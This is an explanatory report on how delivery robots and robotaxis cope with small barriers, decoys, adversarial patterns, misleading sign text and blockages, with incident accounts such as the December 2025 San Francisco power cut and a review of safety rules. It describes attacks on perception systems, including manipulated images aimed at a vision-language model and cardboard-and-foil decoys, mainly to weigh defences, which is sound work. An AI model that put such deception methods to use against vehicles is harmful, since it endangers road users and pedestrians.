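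*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) offers a compromise by testing the influence of text before trusting it. The software finds writing that may affect the model's answer, replaces it with two different irrelevant texts and compares the answers. On three collections of manipulated images, it achieved a recovery rate of 67.9 to 75.0% and a harm rate of 0.5 to 1.1%. If the harm rate were the same on the road, a car that consulted the model about 500 genuine signs a day would get roughly three to five of them wrong because of the defence. The method suits questions whose answer should not depend on the writing, such as whether a roof is empty. On a road-closure sign, the writing is the only evidence of the closure, so replacing it removes the warning.

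## Delivery robots on pavements: kerbs, planks and other small barriers

Delivery robots are roughly knee-high, move at about walking pace, and can get stuck on things a car would roll over. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) draws on 177 TikTok videos of delivery robots and describes three typical kinds of trouble: people are in the robot's way, it needs somebody to press the button at a crossing, or it is physically stuck. People post the videos they find funny or annoying, so the collection does not show how common each kind is.

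### Barriers a robot cannot cross

Cheon and Shin walked beside delivery robots in two districts of Seoul for *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026). One model measured about 73 by 55 by 73 cm, which leaves room only for small wheels.

Wheel size limits the height of step that a robot can climb. A wheel pressed against a step has to pull itself up by friction, and the higher the edge, the more it pushes the wheel back instead of up. If a vehicle drives all its wheels, carries its weight evenly and starts from a standstill, the highest step it can climb is roughly

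h = 2r × μ² ÷ (1 + μ²)

where r is the radius of the wheel and μ is the coefficient of friction, a measure of grip. The table assumes μ = 0.7 for dry ground and 0.4 for wet ground.

| | Robot, wheel radius 10 cm | Car, wheel radius 33 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Highest step, dry | 6.6 cm | 22 cm |
| Highest step, wet | 2.8 cm | 9 cm |

A plank 4 cm thick would therefore stop this robot in the rain but not on a dry day, and a car would roll over it in either case. A 12 cm kerb would stop the robot in any weather. These limits are rough because the formula ignores the weight that shifts to the rear wheels as the front rises, and because a run-up or extra wheels on pivoting arms can help a robot climb.

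The robot's underside has to clear the object too. A robot with 5 cm of ground clearance might get its front wheels over a 6 cm plank and then get stuck with its underside resting on the plank.

Much smaller features caused trouble for robots in Seoul. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) lists drainage grates, slight slopes and tactile paving, the raised pattern that guides blind pedestrians. Some robots stalled on the ramps between pavement and road. Weather can also create barriers. Popular Science describes one video of a Coco delivery robot spinning its wheels in snow and another of one submerged in flood water. Better perception could help a robot choose a different route, but it would not get it over a kerb.

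### Barriers it could pass but will not

Other barriers leave enough room for the robot to pass, but it stops because of its safety margin. Suppose a rubbish bin 60 cm wide stands at the edge of a pavement 1.5 m wide, leaving a gap of 90 cm. A robot 55 cm wide that keeps 15 cm clear on each side needs 85 cm and drives through. With a margin of 20 cm it needs 95 cm and stops, although it would fit with 35 cm to spare. Apollo stopped between two cardboard boxes because of the same kind of fault, a fixed buffer.

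A Seoul shopkeeper told Cheon and Shin that a parked bicycle sometimes blocks the robot, which "just waits until someone moves it". The remark doesn't show whether the robot had room to pass. Somebody has to move the bicycle if the gap is too narrow, but if the robot is only keeping too wide a safety margin, a margin that shrinks at low speed, as Wan and colleagues suggested for Apollo, could let it through.

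The Seoul robots drove round boxes, signs, dogs and other robots in silence, but when a person stood in the way they honked or played a recorded request to let them pass. This works because most people step aside, but it gives the robot no way past somebody who refuses to move, such as Carolyn Marvin, whom police arrested in Philadelphia for blocking a robot.

Removing the barrier does not always restart the robot at once. The Star (2022) describes a group of Starship delivery robots that could not get round a pile of discarded electric scooters on a Los Angeles campus. Bystanders moved the scooters and were irritated when the robots did not respond. The robots may have stayed still because the helpers were standing inside their safety distance.

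### Jams, kicks and a canal

Chicago has about 100 delivery robots, from the companies Coco and Serve, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*. On 31 August 2026, several Coco robots clogged a pavement there. The company said an error had made them all change route at once as they left their station for the day, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Nobody had blocked the robots, but a pavement is narrow enough for a few of them to block one another.

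People often interfere with delivery robots more crudely than with robotaxis, because one person can tip a delivery robot over. Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago* cites city records of a Coco robot that ended up in a canal in July 2025 and three Serve robots that somebody flipped that December, one of them during a delivery. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that somebody in Philadelphia kicked over an Uber Eats robot around midnight in late March 2026, and that a pedestrian had sat on another during a delivery earlier that month. A robot on its side needs a person to set it upright, however good its software is.

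Coco and Serve robots covered nearly 30,000 miles of Chicago pavement in 2025, and the companies reported only a handful of safety incidents. If four robots had been flipped or had ended up in a canal, that would be one incident per 7,500 miles. The full rate of interference would be higher, because minor cases rarely reach the city's records. CBS News notes that the permits require companies to report injuries, which briefly blocking a robot doesn't cause.

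The companies' chief executives told Business Insider that most people ignore the robots and some help them (*Can humans and robots peacefully co-exist?*, 2026). They have an interest in saying so, but the number of deliveries suggests that interference has not made the service unworkable. Starship alone went from 500,000 deliveries worldwide in 2020 to 3 million by February 2022 (Gehrke, Russo and colleagues, *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, 2022).

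Companies' delivery totals do not show how often staff had to help the robots. In Seoul, employees in ordinary clothes followed the robots, carrying controllers so they could change a robot's route or speed, and hid when a customer came to collect an order.

### Asking a passer-by

People near a delivery robot on a pavement could move a bicycle or confirm that a puddle is shallow. Yu, Wang and colleagues tested how often passers-by help in *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025). On a university campus in Sydney, hidden researchers drove a robot up to a puddle with leaves in it and left it there as if it were stuck, although it could have continued safely. Two lenses on top flipped open, and anyone who looked in saw a picture of the puddle and a request for help. The researchers later added a waving flag and a beep.

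People helped 29 times in 15.5 hours, or about once every half-hour. Roughly 13,000 people passed the three sites, so about one in every 450 helped. The busiest site had almost four times the foot traffic of the next busiest, but people helped slightly less often there.

In 23 of the 29 cases, people told the robot to go on. In four they cleared the path, and in two they pushed the robot forward. Of 21 people who noticed the robot but walked on, nine had not realised it needed help, and five thought they should not touch somebody else's property.

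A plain spoken request would probably have drawn more help, since it would at least have cleared up the first misunderstanding. Yu and colleagues did not use one because people in an earlier laboratory study had found it impolite. But even if help came three times as often, the robot would wait about ten minutes on average, which is a long time for a hot meal. A remote agent with a camera view would advise the robot sooner, and a passer-by is most useful when something has to be lifted or pushed.

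Advice from strangers carries the same risk as a written sign, because the robot cannot check who is giving it. A prankster could tell it to drive into a deep puddle or off the kerb. The robot could safely follow a stranger's advice to go on when the step is one it can reverse, such as creeping a few centimetres into the water, as long as it keeps using its own sensors to rule out anything more dangerous.

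### What low speed and weight allow

The energy of a moving vehicle is

E = ½mv²

where m is its mass and v its speed. A 50 kg robot at 1.5 m/s has about 56 joules. A 2,000 kg car at 10 m/s has 100,000 joules, nearly 1,800 times as much. If the robot slows to 0.2 m/s, its energy falls to 1 joule, about that of a small apple dropped from a height of one metre.

A slow robot can investigate an obstacle by edging forward until its cameras have a better view. It can also back off and approach from another angle, which would reveal whether anybody stands behind a cardboard cutout. Cars can do some of this in an empty car park, but it would be reckless in traffic, where vehicles behind them make reversing dangerous.

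The robot could also push the obstacle gently to see whether it moves. An empty 2 kg box slides on concrete when pushed with about 8 newtons, while a bollard does not move. Software could limit the motors to a push of 20 newtons and treat anything that slides as movable and anything else as fixed. The limit is essential because a 50 kg robot with good grip can push with more than 300 newtons even when it is barely moving. The Seoul and Sydney studies did not test this method, so these figures come from mechanics and do not show that it works on a street.

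Delivery robots can cause damage even at ordinary speed. In March 2026, a Serve robot and a Coco robot each shattered a glass panel of a Chicago bus shelter within a few days. Coco said its robots go no faster than about 5 mph (8 km/h). At that speed a 50 kg robot has about 125 joules of kinetic energy, which was evidently enough to break the glass if the robots weighed roughly that much. Security video shows the Serve robot rolling straight into the panel, likely because light passes through clean glass, so cameras and lidar both tend to show the space behind it. Serve has since changed how its robots behave near bus shelters. The fix relies on the shelters' known locations instead of detecting the glass.

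### People who cannot step aside

The main argument against letting robots push is that the test is least reliable where an error does most harm. A wheelchair and its user may together weigh 100 kg, but with the brakes off they need a push of only about 15 newtons to keep rolling on a smooth pavement, which is below the 20-newton limit suggested above. A robot that had failed to recognise the wheelchair would detect that it moved and keep pushing, perhaps towards the kerb. A pram would pass the test even more easily. A blind person may have no warning before the robot touches them, and a small child could lose their balance.

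Delivery robots and pedestrians come very close even without deliberate interference. Gehrke and colleagues filmed Starship robots at ten places on the Northern Arizona University campus for five days. They measured the time between one party leaving a spot and the other reaching it, and classed any gap of up to 1.5 seconds as a dangerous conflict. After they excluded cases in which people had approached a robot on purpose, 201 encounters remained. Forty were dangerous, 38 of them with pedestrians. In 12 cases the gap was zero, meaning that the robot and the other party collided or that part of a person's body was directly above the robot.

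In 57% of the encounters the robot reached the spot first, and Gehrke and colleagues counted whoever came first as having started the conflict. A pedestrian who walks closely behind a passing robot would therefore fall into the same category as one whom the robot cut off. The data are not enough to support the claim in Policy Options that the robots were mostly to blame for such conflicts.

In the best-documented conflicts with disabled people, the robot had stopped or was trying to yield. Policy Options reports that in 2019 a woman in Pittsburgh crossed a busy junction in her wheelchair but could not get on to the pavement because a robot was in the way. She was stuck in the street as the traffic lights changed. In *The robots occupying our sidewalks*, the deafblind writer Haben Girma describes waiting for a robot to back up, which it never did. She could walk round it, but a wheelchair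 user might not have been able to.

In September 2025, a Serve robot in West Hollywood repeatedly moved into the path of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and was riding a mobility scooter. It then stopped as he sped up to get past, and he ran into it. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) reports Serve's explanation that the system that predicts where pedestrians want to go, so that the robot can give way, had instead put it in Chaney's path. Serve said the robot then came to a full stop, its "fail-safe state", because a person was so close. KABC's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025) reports that Chaney also said the robot then backed into him, which Serve's account omits.

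The robot and Chaney may have repeatedly moved to the same side, as two people sometimes do when they meet in a corridor. The robot could have avoided this by choosing one side early and keeping to it, so that Chaney could predict its path. Stopping was also a poor last resort because a scooter was accelerating just behind it.

A needless stop on a wide pavement delays a meal, but on the ramp between road and pavement it can leave a wheelchair user in traffic. A robot that detects that its path is blocked should therefore move off the ramp before it waits for help, even if it has to reverse or take a longer route.

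Serve's co-founder, MJ Burk Chun, told Fortune (2025) that "Robots don't have rights to be on sidewalks, people do". If that is the rule, a robot may nudge an empty box only when it has good evidence that the object is a box and that nobody is close enough to be hurt. Otherwise it has to wait, go round or call for somebody to move the obstacle. Recognising that an object is soft is not enough, as the Tesla that forced its way out between plastic posts in Austin shows.

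Data on the obstacles robots meet can also help pedestrians, since a box that blocks a robot may trip a blind person. Gioino (2026), in *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes*, reports that Coco has arranged to send such data from its robots to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people.

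## Ways to make navigation robust, and what each one costs

MirrorGuard deletes phantoms that mirrors create in lidar data, and PlanFuzz finds rules that freeze a planner, but neither would help a car with a cone on its bonnet. A company that runs robots on public streets also needs remedies for tricks it has not foreseen. Such remedies range from comparing readings from different sensors to employing more remote staff. Most cost money or take time, and those that prevent false stops can also make a robot miss real obstacles.

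### Moving the threshold or improving the detector

Suppose a detector scores everything ahead of a car. Harmless things such as pictures and reflections average 0, and real obstacles average 6. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the planner stops the car for anything that scores above a chosen threshold. All figures in the table are illustrative.

| Stop if the score exceeds | False stops per 100,000 harmless things | Missed per 100,000 real obstacles | Missed by a better detector (real obstacles average 7) |
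|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6,681 | 0.3 | under 0.1 |
| 2.0 | 2,275 | 3 | under 0.1 |
| 2.5 | 621 | 23 | 0.3 |
| 3.0 | 135 | 135 | 3 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 prevents 2,140 false stops but adds 132 missed obstacles. If a false stop costs $20 and a collision costs $2 million, the company saves about $43,000, but the missed obstacles cause $264 million of damage if they all lead to collisions. Even if harmless things were 1,000 times as common as real obstacles, the company would save only about $43 million.

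The better detector gives harmless things the same scores as before but gives real obstacles an average score of 7. With a threshold of 3, it misses as few obstacles as the old detector did with a threshold of 2 and causes 94% fewer false stops. Engineers therefore gain much more from evidence that separates real obstacles from harmless things than from making the same detector less sensitive.

### Checks between sensors and over time

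A second or third sensor can supply such evidence. Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar each report a nonexistent obstacle 1% of the time and miss a real one 2% of the time, and their errors are independent. The combined error rates depend on how many sensors must agree before the car stops.

| Rule for stopping | Nonexistent obstacles accepted | Real obstacles missed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 2% |
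| Any one of three | 3% | 0.0008% |
| At least two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 5.9% |

Two-out-of-three voting produces fewer false stops and fewer missed obstacles than a single sensor. A cautious company, though, probably starts with a rule that stops the robot when any one of three sensors detects an obstacle. Compared with that rule, voting cuts false stops a hundredfold but misses about 150 times as many real obstacles.

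The sensors' errors are also not independent in practice. Zhu and colleagues' cardboard and foil defeated three sensors at once. Radar barely detects wooden planks and plastic cones, so for these objects two-out-of-three voting in effect requires the camera and the lidar to agree.

Software can also compare successive frames. Many phantoms flicker, so a planner that waits for three detections in a row will ignore most of them, but detections of real obstacles can flicker too. If a detector picks up a poorly lit pedestrian in 70% of frames, it needs 6.4 frames on average to detect the person three times in a row, compared with 1.4 for a single detection. At ten frames a second, a car doing 50 km/h travels almost 7 m in the extra time. A planner can recover part of that distance by braking gently at the first detection and hard only after three in a row.

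### Maps, and warnings shared across a fleet

Many robotaxis carry a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, signs and buildings. A stop sign that is missing from the map suggests a decoy. The map also covers permanent objects that sensors handle badly, such as the glass bus shelters that Serve's delivery robots now treat with more care. It can't help with a box or a pedestrian, because maps don't include temporary or moving objects. If a wall across a road were painted to look like more road, the map would reinforce the illusion by showing open road there.

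A mismatch with the map is also weak evidence of a decoy, because the map may be out of date. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that a city has put up a new stop sign at a given junction since the last map update, and a one in a million chance that somebody has faked one there. An unlisted sign is then 100 times more likely to be real than fake, so the car should obey it. If the car ignored unlisted signs, it would miss 100 real ones for every false stop it avoided.

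The comparison with the map can itself go wrong. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider and a traffic sign. NHTSA found that a diagnostic function could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's position, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The mistake shut down the driving system, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. So an extra check needs a safe response when it fails, such as a controlled slowdown.

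A fleet can also add temporary blockages to its map, so that when a box stops one car, the company can route the others around that street. Suppose 20 of its cars use the street each hour, the box would delay each by ten minutes, and a detour adds three minutes. Sharing the blockage would cut the fleet's delay in the first hour from 200 car-minutes to 67, because the first car would lose ten minutes and the other 19 would lose three each.

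But if somebody removes the box right after the first car reports it, the 19 detours waste 57 car-minutes. Shared warnings also make a decoy more powerful, because fooling one car can close a street to the whole fleet. A company can limit the damage by letting warnings expire after a few minutes and sending one car to check the street. It also has to spread the detours over several streets to avoid a jam like the one in Chicago, where Coco robots jammed a pavement by all changing route at once.

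When cars share warnings, they miss few additional obstacles as long as a warning can only close streets. Sharing reports that an object is harmless is more dangerous, because cars that stop checking may drive into whatever has replaced that object.

### A second look, then another route

A robot in doubt can slow down and look again. Suppose a first glimpse leaves a 1% chance that an obstacle is real. Each further look detects a real obstacle 90% of the time and reports a nonexistent one 10% of the time. One look that detects nothing lowers the chance to 0.11%, two lower it to 0.012%, three to 0.0014% and four to 0.00015%. With the stopping threshold of 0.001% used earlier, the car needs four such looks before it drives on.

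Slowing down also makes a mistake less harmful. If a collision at walking pace costs $20,000 instead of $2,000,000, the threshold rises to 0.1%, and two clear looks are enough.

The calculation assumes that each look provides new information. Four frames taken from nearly the same place in less than half a second tend to repeat the same error, so the robot has to change its viewpoint. Suppose it moves half a metre sideways to check whether a figure is flat or has parts 20 cm further back. With the 1,000-pixel lens used earlier, those parts shift relative to the front by only a quarter of a pixel when the figure is 20 m away, but by almost 4 pixels at 5 m. The sideways move is therefore much more informative if the robot creeps closer first.

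Delivery robots can slow down unexpectedly at little risk, but a car that does so risks being hit from behind. The California State Assembly's paper cites research in which 58% of the driverless-car crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. The figure doesn't show how many followed needless braking, since drivers also hit cars that have stopped for good reasons.

If the doubt remains or the obstacle is real, the robot can take another route. When it can't predict how long the blockage will last, it can wait only as long as the detour would take. If the detour adds four minutes, the robot waits up to four minutes before turning round. In the worst case, it loses eight minutes instead of four, but if the blockage clears after one minute, it loses only that minute. The delay is never more than twice the shortest delay possible with perfect foresight.

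In a traffic lane, the wait should be shorter, because a stopped car delays other people too. Rerouting also needs space. A car in a narrow street may have to reverse towards cyclists, and a car surrounded by a ring of cones, like the one in Denver, has no way out.

### The price of a stop

Planners could include delays to other people in the cost of stopping. During San Francisco's power cut of December 2025, a stopped Waymo delayed one public transport vehicle by 41 minutes, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing on behalf of the city's transport and emergency services. If 50 people were on board and their time was worth $20 an hour each, the delay cost about $680, or 34 times the $20 assumed for a false stop.

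Putting $700 into the formula raises the stopping threshold from 0.001% to 0.035%. The car would ignore some objects that are very unlikely to be people, but it would still stop for one with a 1% chance of being a person. The cost of other people's time is therefore a strong reason to pull out of the lane quickly, but only a weak reason to drive at an object that might be a person.

A time limit on stops should work the same way. A stationary figure is no less likely to be a person after five minutes than after one, unless the robot has gathered new evidence. But a long wait does suggest that the obstacle won't leave by itself, so the limit should trigger a different action, such as rerouting, pulling over or calling for help. It should never allow the robot to drive through. Apollo needed such a limit when parked bicycles kept it stopped at a stop sign.

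A general preference for progress is riskier than a time limit. In the simulated drives described earlier, this preference led to more completed routes but also more collisions.

Waymo's experience with flooded roads shows how hard it is to balance avoiding deep water against keeping traffic moving. In May 2026 it recalled cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road without stopping. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November the company paused its service there during a storm because several of its cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. There is no evidence that the May repair caused the November jams. Stopping short of deep water is correct, but the stopped cars can still block traffic if they cannot find another route.

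### Training on decoys and adversarial patterns

Engineers can show a recognition model decoys during training. In adversarial training, the usual method against computed patterns, they look for the model's numbers θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

average over the training images of [ max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is an alteration to the image, and Δ is the set of alterations the engineers chose to consider. The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. For each image, the training program searches for the most harmful alteration in the set and adjusts the model to withstand it. With a ten-step search, training needs roughly 11 times as much computing as usual.

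The method protects only against alterations in Δ, or ones similar to them. A model trained on small stickers has not been trained on a large poster, different foil or a mirror. Engineers have to define Δ in advance, and an attacker can then look for something outside it. Zhu and colleagues' retraining was only a partial defence even against the kind of object it was designed for.

Detectors trained in simulation can fail on real recordings even when the trick stays the same. Bouferroum and colleagues trained five published detectors on simulated mirror phantoms and ran them on real lidar recordings. The detectors deleted far more genuine points than phantom ones, an error that could make a car miss obstacles. Bouferroum and colleagues had an interest in this result because they were promoting a rival filter. The result is still plausible, because LMNet removed nearly all of a phantom when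 its training data included real recordings with similar mirrors.

How engineers label decoys in the training data matters as much as the number of examples. If they label cardboard people "harmless", the model may learn to treat anybody who stands very still as harmless. They can use the label "person-shaped object, avoid" to prevent that error, but the robot will then make some false stops.

### Official data on road closures

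A car can check a row of cones against official records of closures. US road agencies can publish these records in a common format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, which the federal Department of Transportation supports. Each entry gives the location, times and affected lanes, and the agency can mark whether the location and times are verified or only estimated.

Closure records are less precise than the cones about where a closure is. An error of 4 m in a recorded position can shift a closure into the next lane, since highway lanes are usually no wider than 3.6 m. A crew may also start late or finish early. The records can therefore be used to make a car more cautious but, as the unscheduled traffic break on Interstate 280 showed, should never make it less cautious. That rule prevents missed closures, but it doesn't help when a prankster puts cones on a street with no listed closure.

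Official data can also fail to keep a road clear even when it arrives on time. During the power cut, San Francisco firefighters went to a fire near Grant Avenue. According to SFMTA, the city messaged driverless-car companies at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. to avoid the area. At 5:43, dispatchers had to ask Waymo to remove a car that was completely blocking the avenue, and ten minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold.

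California now requires companies to direct their cars out of a restricted zone within two minutes of receiving such a message from an emergency official, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). This works only for cars that can still move. The channel must also be secure against forgery, since a false message could clear a district of robotaxis more effectively than cones could.

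### How many remote staff are enough

When everything else fails, the robot needs a person. The number of agents that requests keep busy is

requests per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

so 60 blockages an hour at ten minutes each keep 60 × 10 ÷ 60 = 10 agents fully busy. Ten agents are not enough in practice, because requests arrive irregularly and an agent cannot use a quiet minute to work ahead. With exactly ten, the queue tends to keep growing.

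Erlang C, the standard formula for telephone queues, gives the average wait for larger teams. With 11 agents, a car waits almost seven minutes for an answer. With 12, it waits a little over two minutes, and with 15, about 12 seconds. To keep the wait that short, a company needs about 50% more staff than the simple sum gives. If an agent costs $30 an hour, five extra posts staffed around the clock cost $1.3 million a year, mostly for time agents spend waiting for calls.

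In an emergency, requests can exceed even generous spare capacity. If they double to 120 an hour, 12 agents can answer only 72, so the queue grows by 48 cars every hour. A car that joins after the first hour waits 40 minutes.

Remote agents can help with misread scenes, but a crew has to go out for a car that is trapped or has a cone on it. Crews are slower than agents and have to drive through traffic. Remote help can also lead to more missed obstacles, since an agent with 48 cars waiting may look at the video more briefly before approving a move.

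### The power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that they may cross. Waymo had introduced these confirmations out of caution when its fleet was much smaller.

The state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger service in driverless cars, questioned Waymo in January. Its representative said that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo treated the number of stops as confidential, then published it three weeks later in a filing to the commission.

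In that filing, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops, almost two per car, that lasted two minutes or longer and in which the car could not continue without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or others had to retrieve the rest, at most 63 cars. Waymo points out that the total includes stops in ordinary congestion and that some of the retrieved cars were outside the flow of traffic.

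The cars coped well for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning cars to its depots because some of its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal and agents took longer to answer. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended rides and stepped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

The backlog probably formed because requests bunched together in the early evening, took much longer than a minute each or competed with requests from other cities. The average number of requests was too low to explain it. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, or roughly 640 an hour over 11 hours. Even if every crossing had needed a one-minute check, the checks would have kept only about 11 agents busy on average, and Waymo reported about 70 on duty worldwide two months later. Waymo has not published the handling times that would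 settle the question.

SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides. Cars were still on the streets then because they had to find a parking place or pass more dark junctions to reach a depot.

One stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The longest call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline calls tied up dispatchers on a day when they were receiving about 40% more emergency calls than usual.

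Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had to move its cars themselves, whereas the city documented at least four. The city's figure is more likely to be right, since its own staff moved the cars and had little time that evening to tell Waymo. But SFMTA acknowledges that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, also noticed that some robotaxis in pictures from that evening were blocking others. An agent who helps one car at a time may help a car that is still blocked by another. Clearing such a jam requires software or staff that can work out which car has to move first.

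Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations. This reduces the load on agents and is cheaper than hiring more of them, but the cars cross more junctions without a human check on evenings when traffic is most chaotic. Waymo has published no figures on how well the change works.

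A second large jam followed on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, attributed much of the disruption to Waymo's cars and wrote that, by some reports, the overrides emergency workers use to move them "did not work as designed". Waymo answered that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events. Crowds and closed streets are a different problem from dark signals, so the jam does not show that the December repairs failed, only that fixing one kind of overload can leave others unsolved.

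### What safety standards cover

Two international standards divide the subject between them, and cheap obstacles fall awkwardly across the boundary.

ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as designed but is inadequate for the situation, such as a camera that cannot recognise a pale lorry against a bright sky. Makers have to look for conditions that trigger such failures, test for them and reduce the risk to a reasonable level. The standard includes foreseeable misuse, but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse of a vehicle's functions. A box that falls off a van is clearly within its scope, but it is debatable whether the same box placed by a prankster is. In practice, a maker that prepares for fallen boxes also solves most of the problem of boxes placed deliberately.

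Under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, makers list possible attacks and rate each for its effect on safety, money, operation and privacy. They also rate its feasibility, for example by the time, skill, knowledge and equipment an attacker needs. Putting a cone on the bonnet would rate as extremely easy and as clearly affecting operation. But the standard concerns a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, and a maker could argue that placing a cone attacks none of them. Semantic denial of service can fall outside both standards because it is deliberate but involves no hacking.

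Both standards prescribe a process of analysis, and neither contains a test with cones, mirrors or printed signs. Because they focus on injury, a harmless ten-minute stop may receive little weight.

UN rules have a similar emphasis. UN Regulation No. 157, for cars that keep their lane on motorways without constant supervision, forbids collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems, drafted later, relies on a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough), company safety management, and reports from the road. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, so neither binds Waymo in San Francisco.

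### What California requires

California's DMV revised its rules in April 2026. Manufacturers must now state in a safety case which standards and methods they applied, according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The DMV doesn't prescribe a standard because it found that no single one covers automated driving. A company can therefore decide how much to protect against pranks, but it must put its approach in writing.

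The rules are more specific about what happens after a car has stopped. From July 2026, companies must answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds, with staff who know the car's situation. Remote assistants need a driving licence and training, and must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, area, road types or hours without revoking its permit, as it did in November when it barred Waymo from freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company is working with the DMV to resume freeway driving.

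Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, but the notice carries no specified penalty, according to the California State Assembly's paper.

Companies must also report "vehicle immobilizations", including how long the car stood, whether it blocked emergency vehicles and whether several cars stopped together. Before this requirement, the DMV learnt of such events from the news and social media. The Assembly's paper gives the 2023 cone protests as an example of the problem. But the definition covers only cars that are stopped in an active traffic lane and that somebody has to retrieve or drive away. It would exclude a car that resumes its trip after a passer-by removes the cone, as well as more than 96% of the stops during the power cut.

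Reports of hard braking have a similar gap. They must include the type of object the software perceived, which could reveal how often cars brake for phantoms. But reports are required only for vehicles with a testing permit, on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph (56 km/h), and only if the car slows by at least 3 m/s. The Tesla that braked from 18 to 14 mph for a projected pedestrian slowed by 1.8 m/s, so its false alarm would have gone unreported even on such a road.
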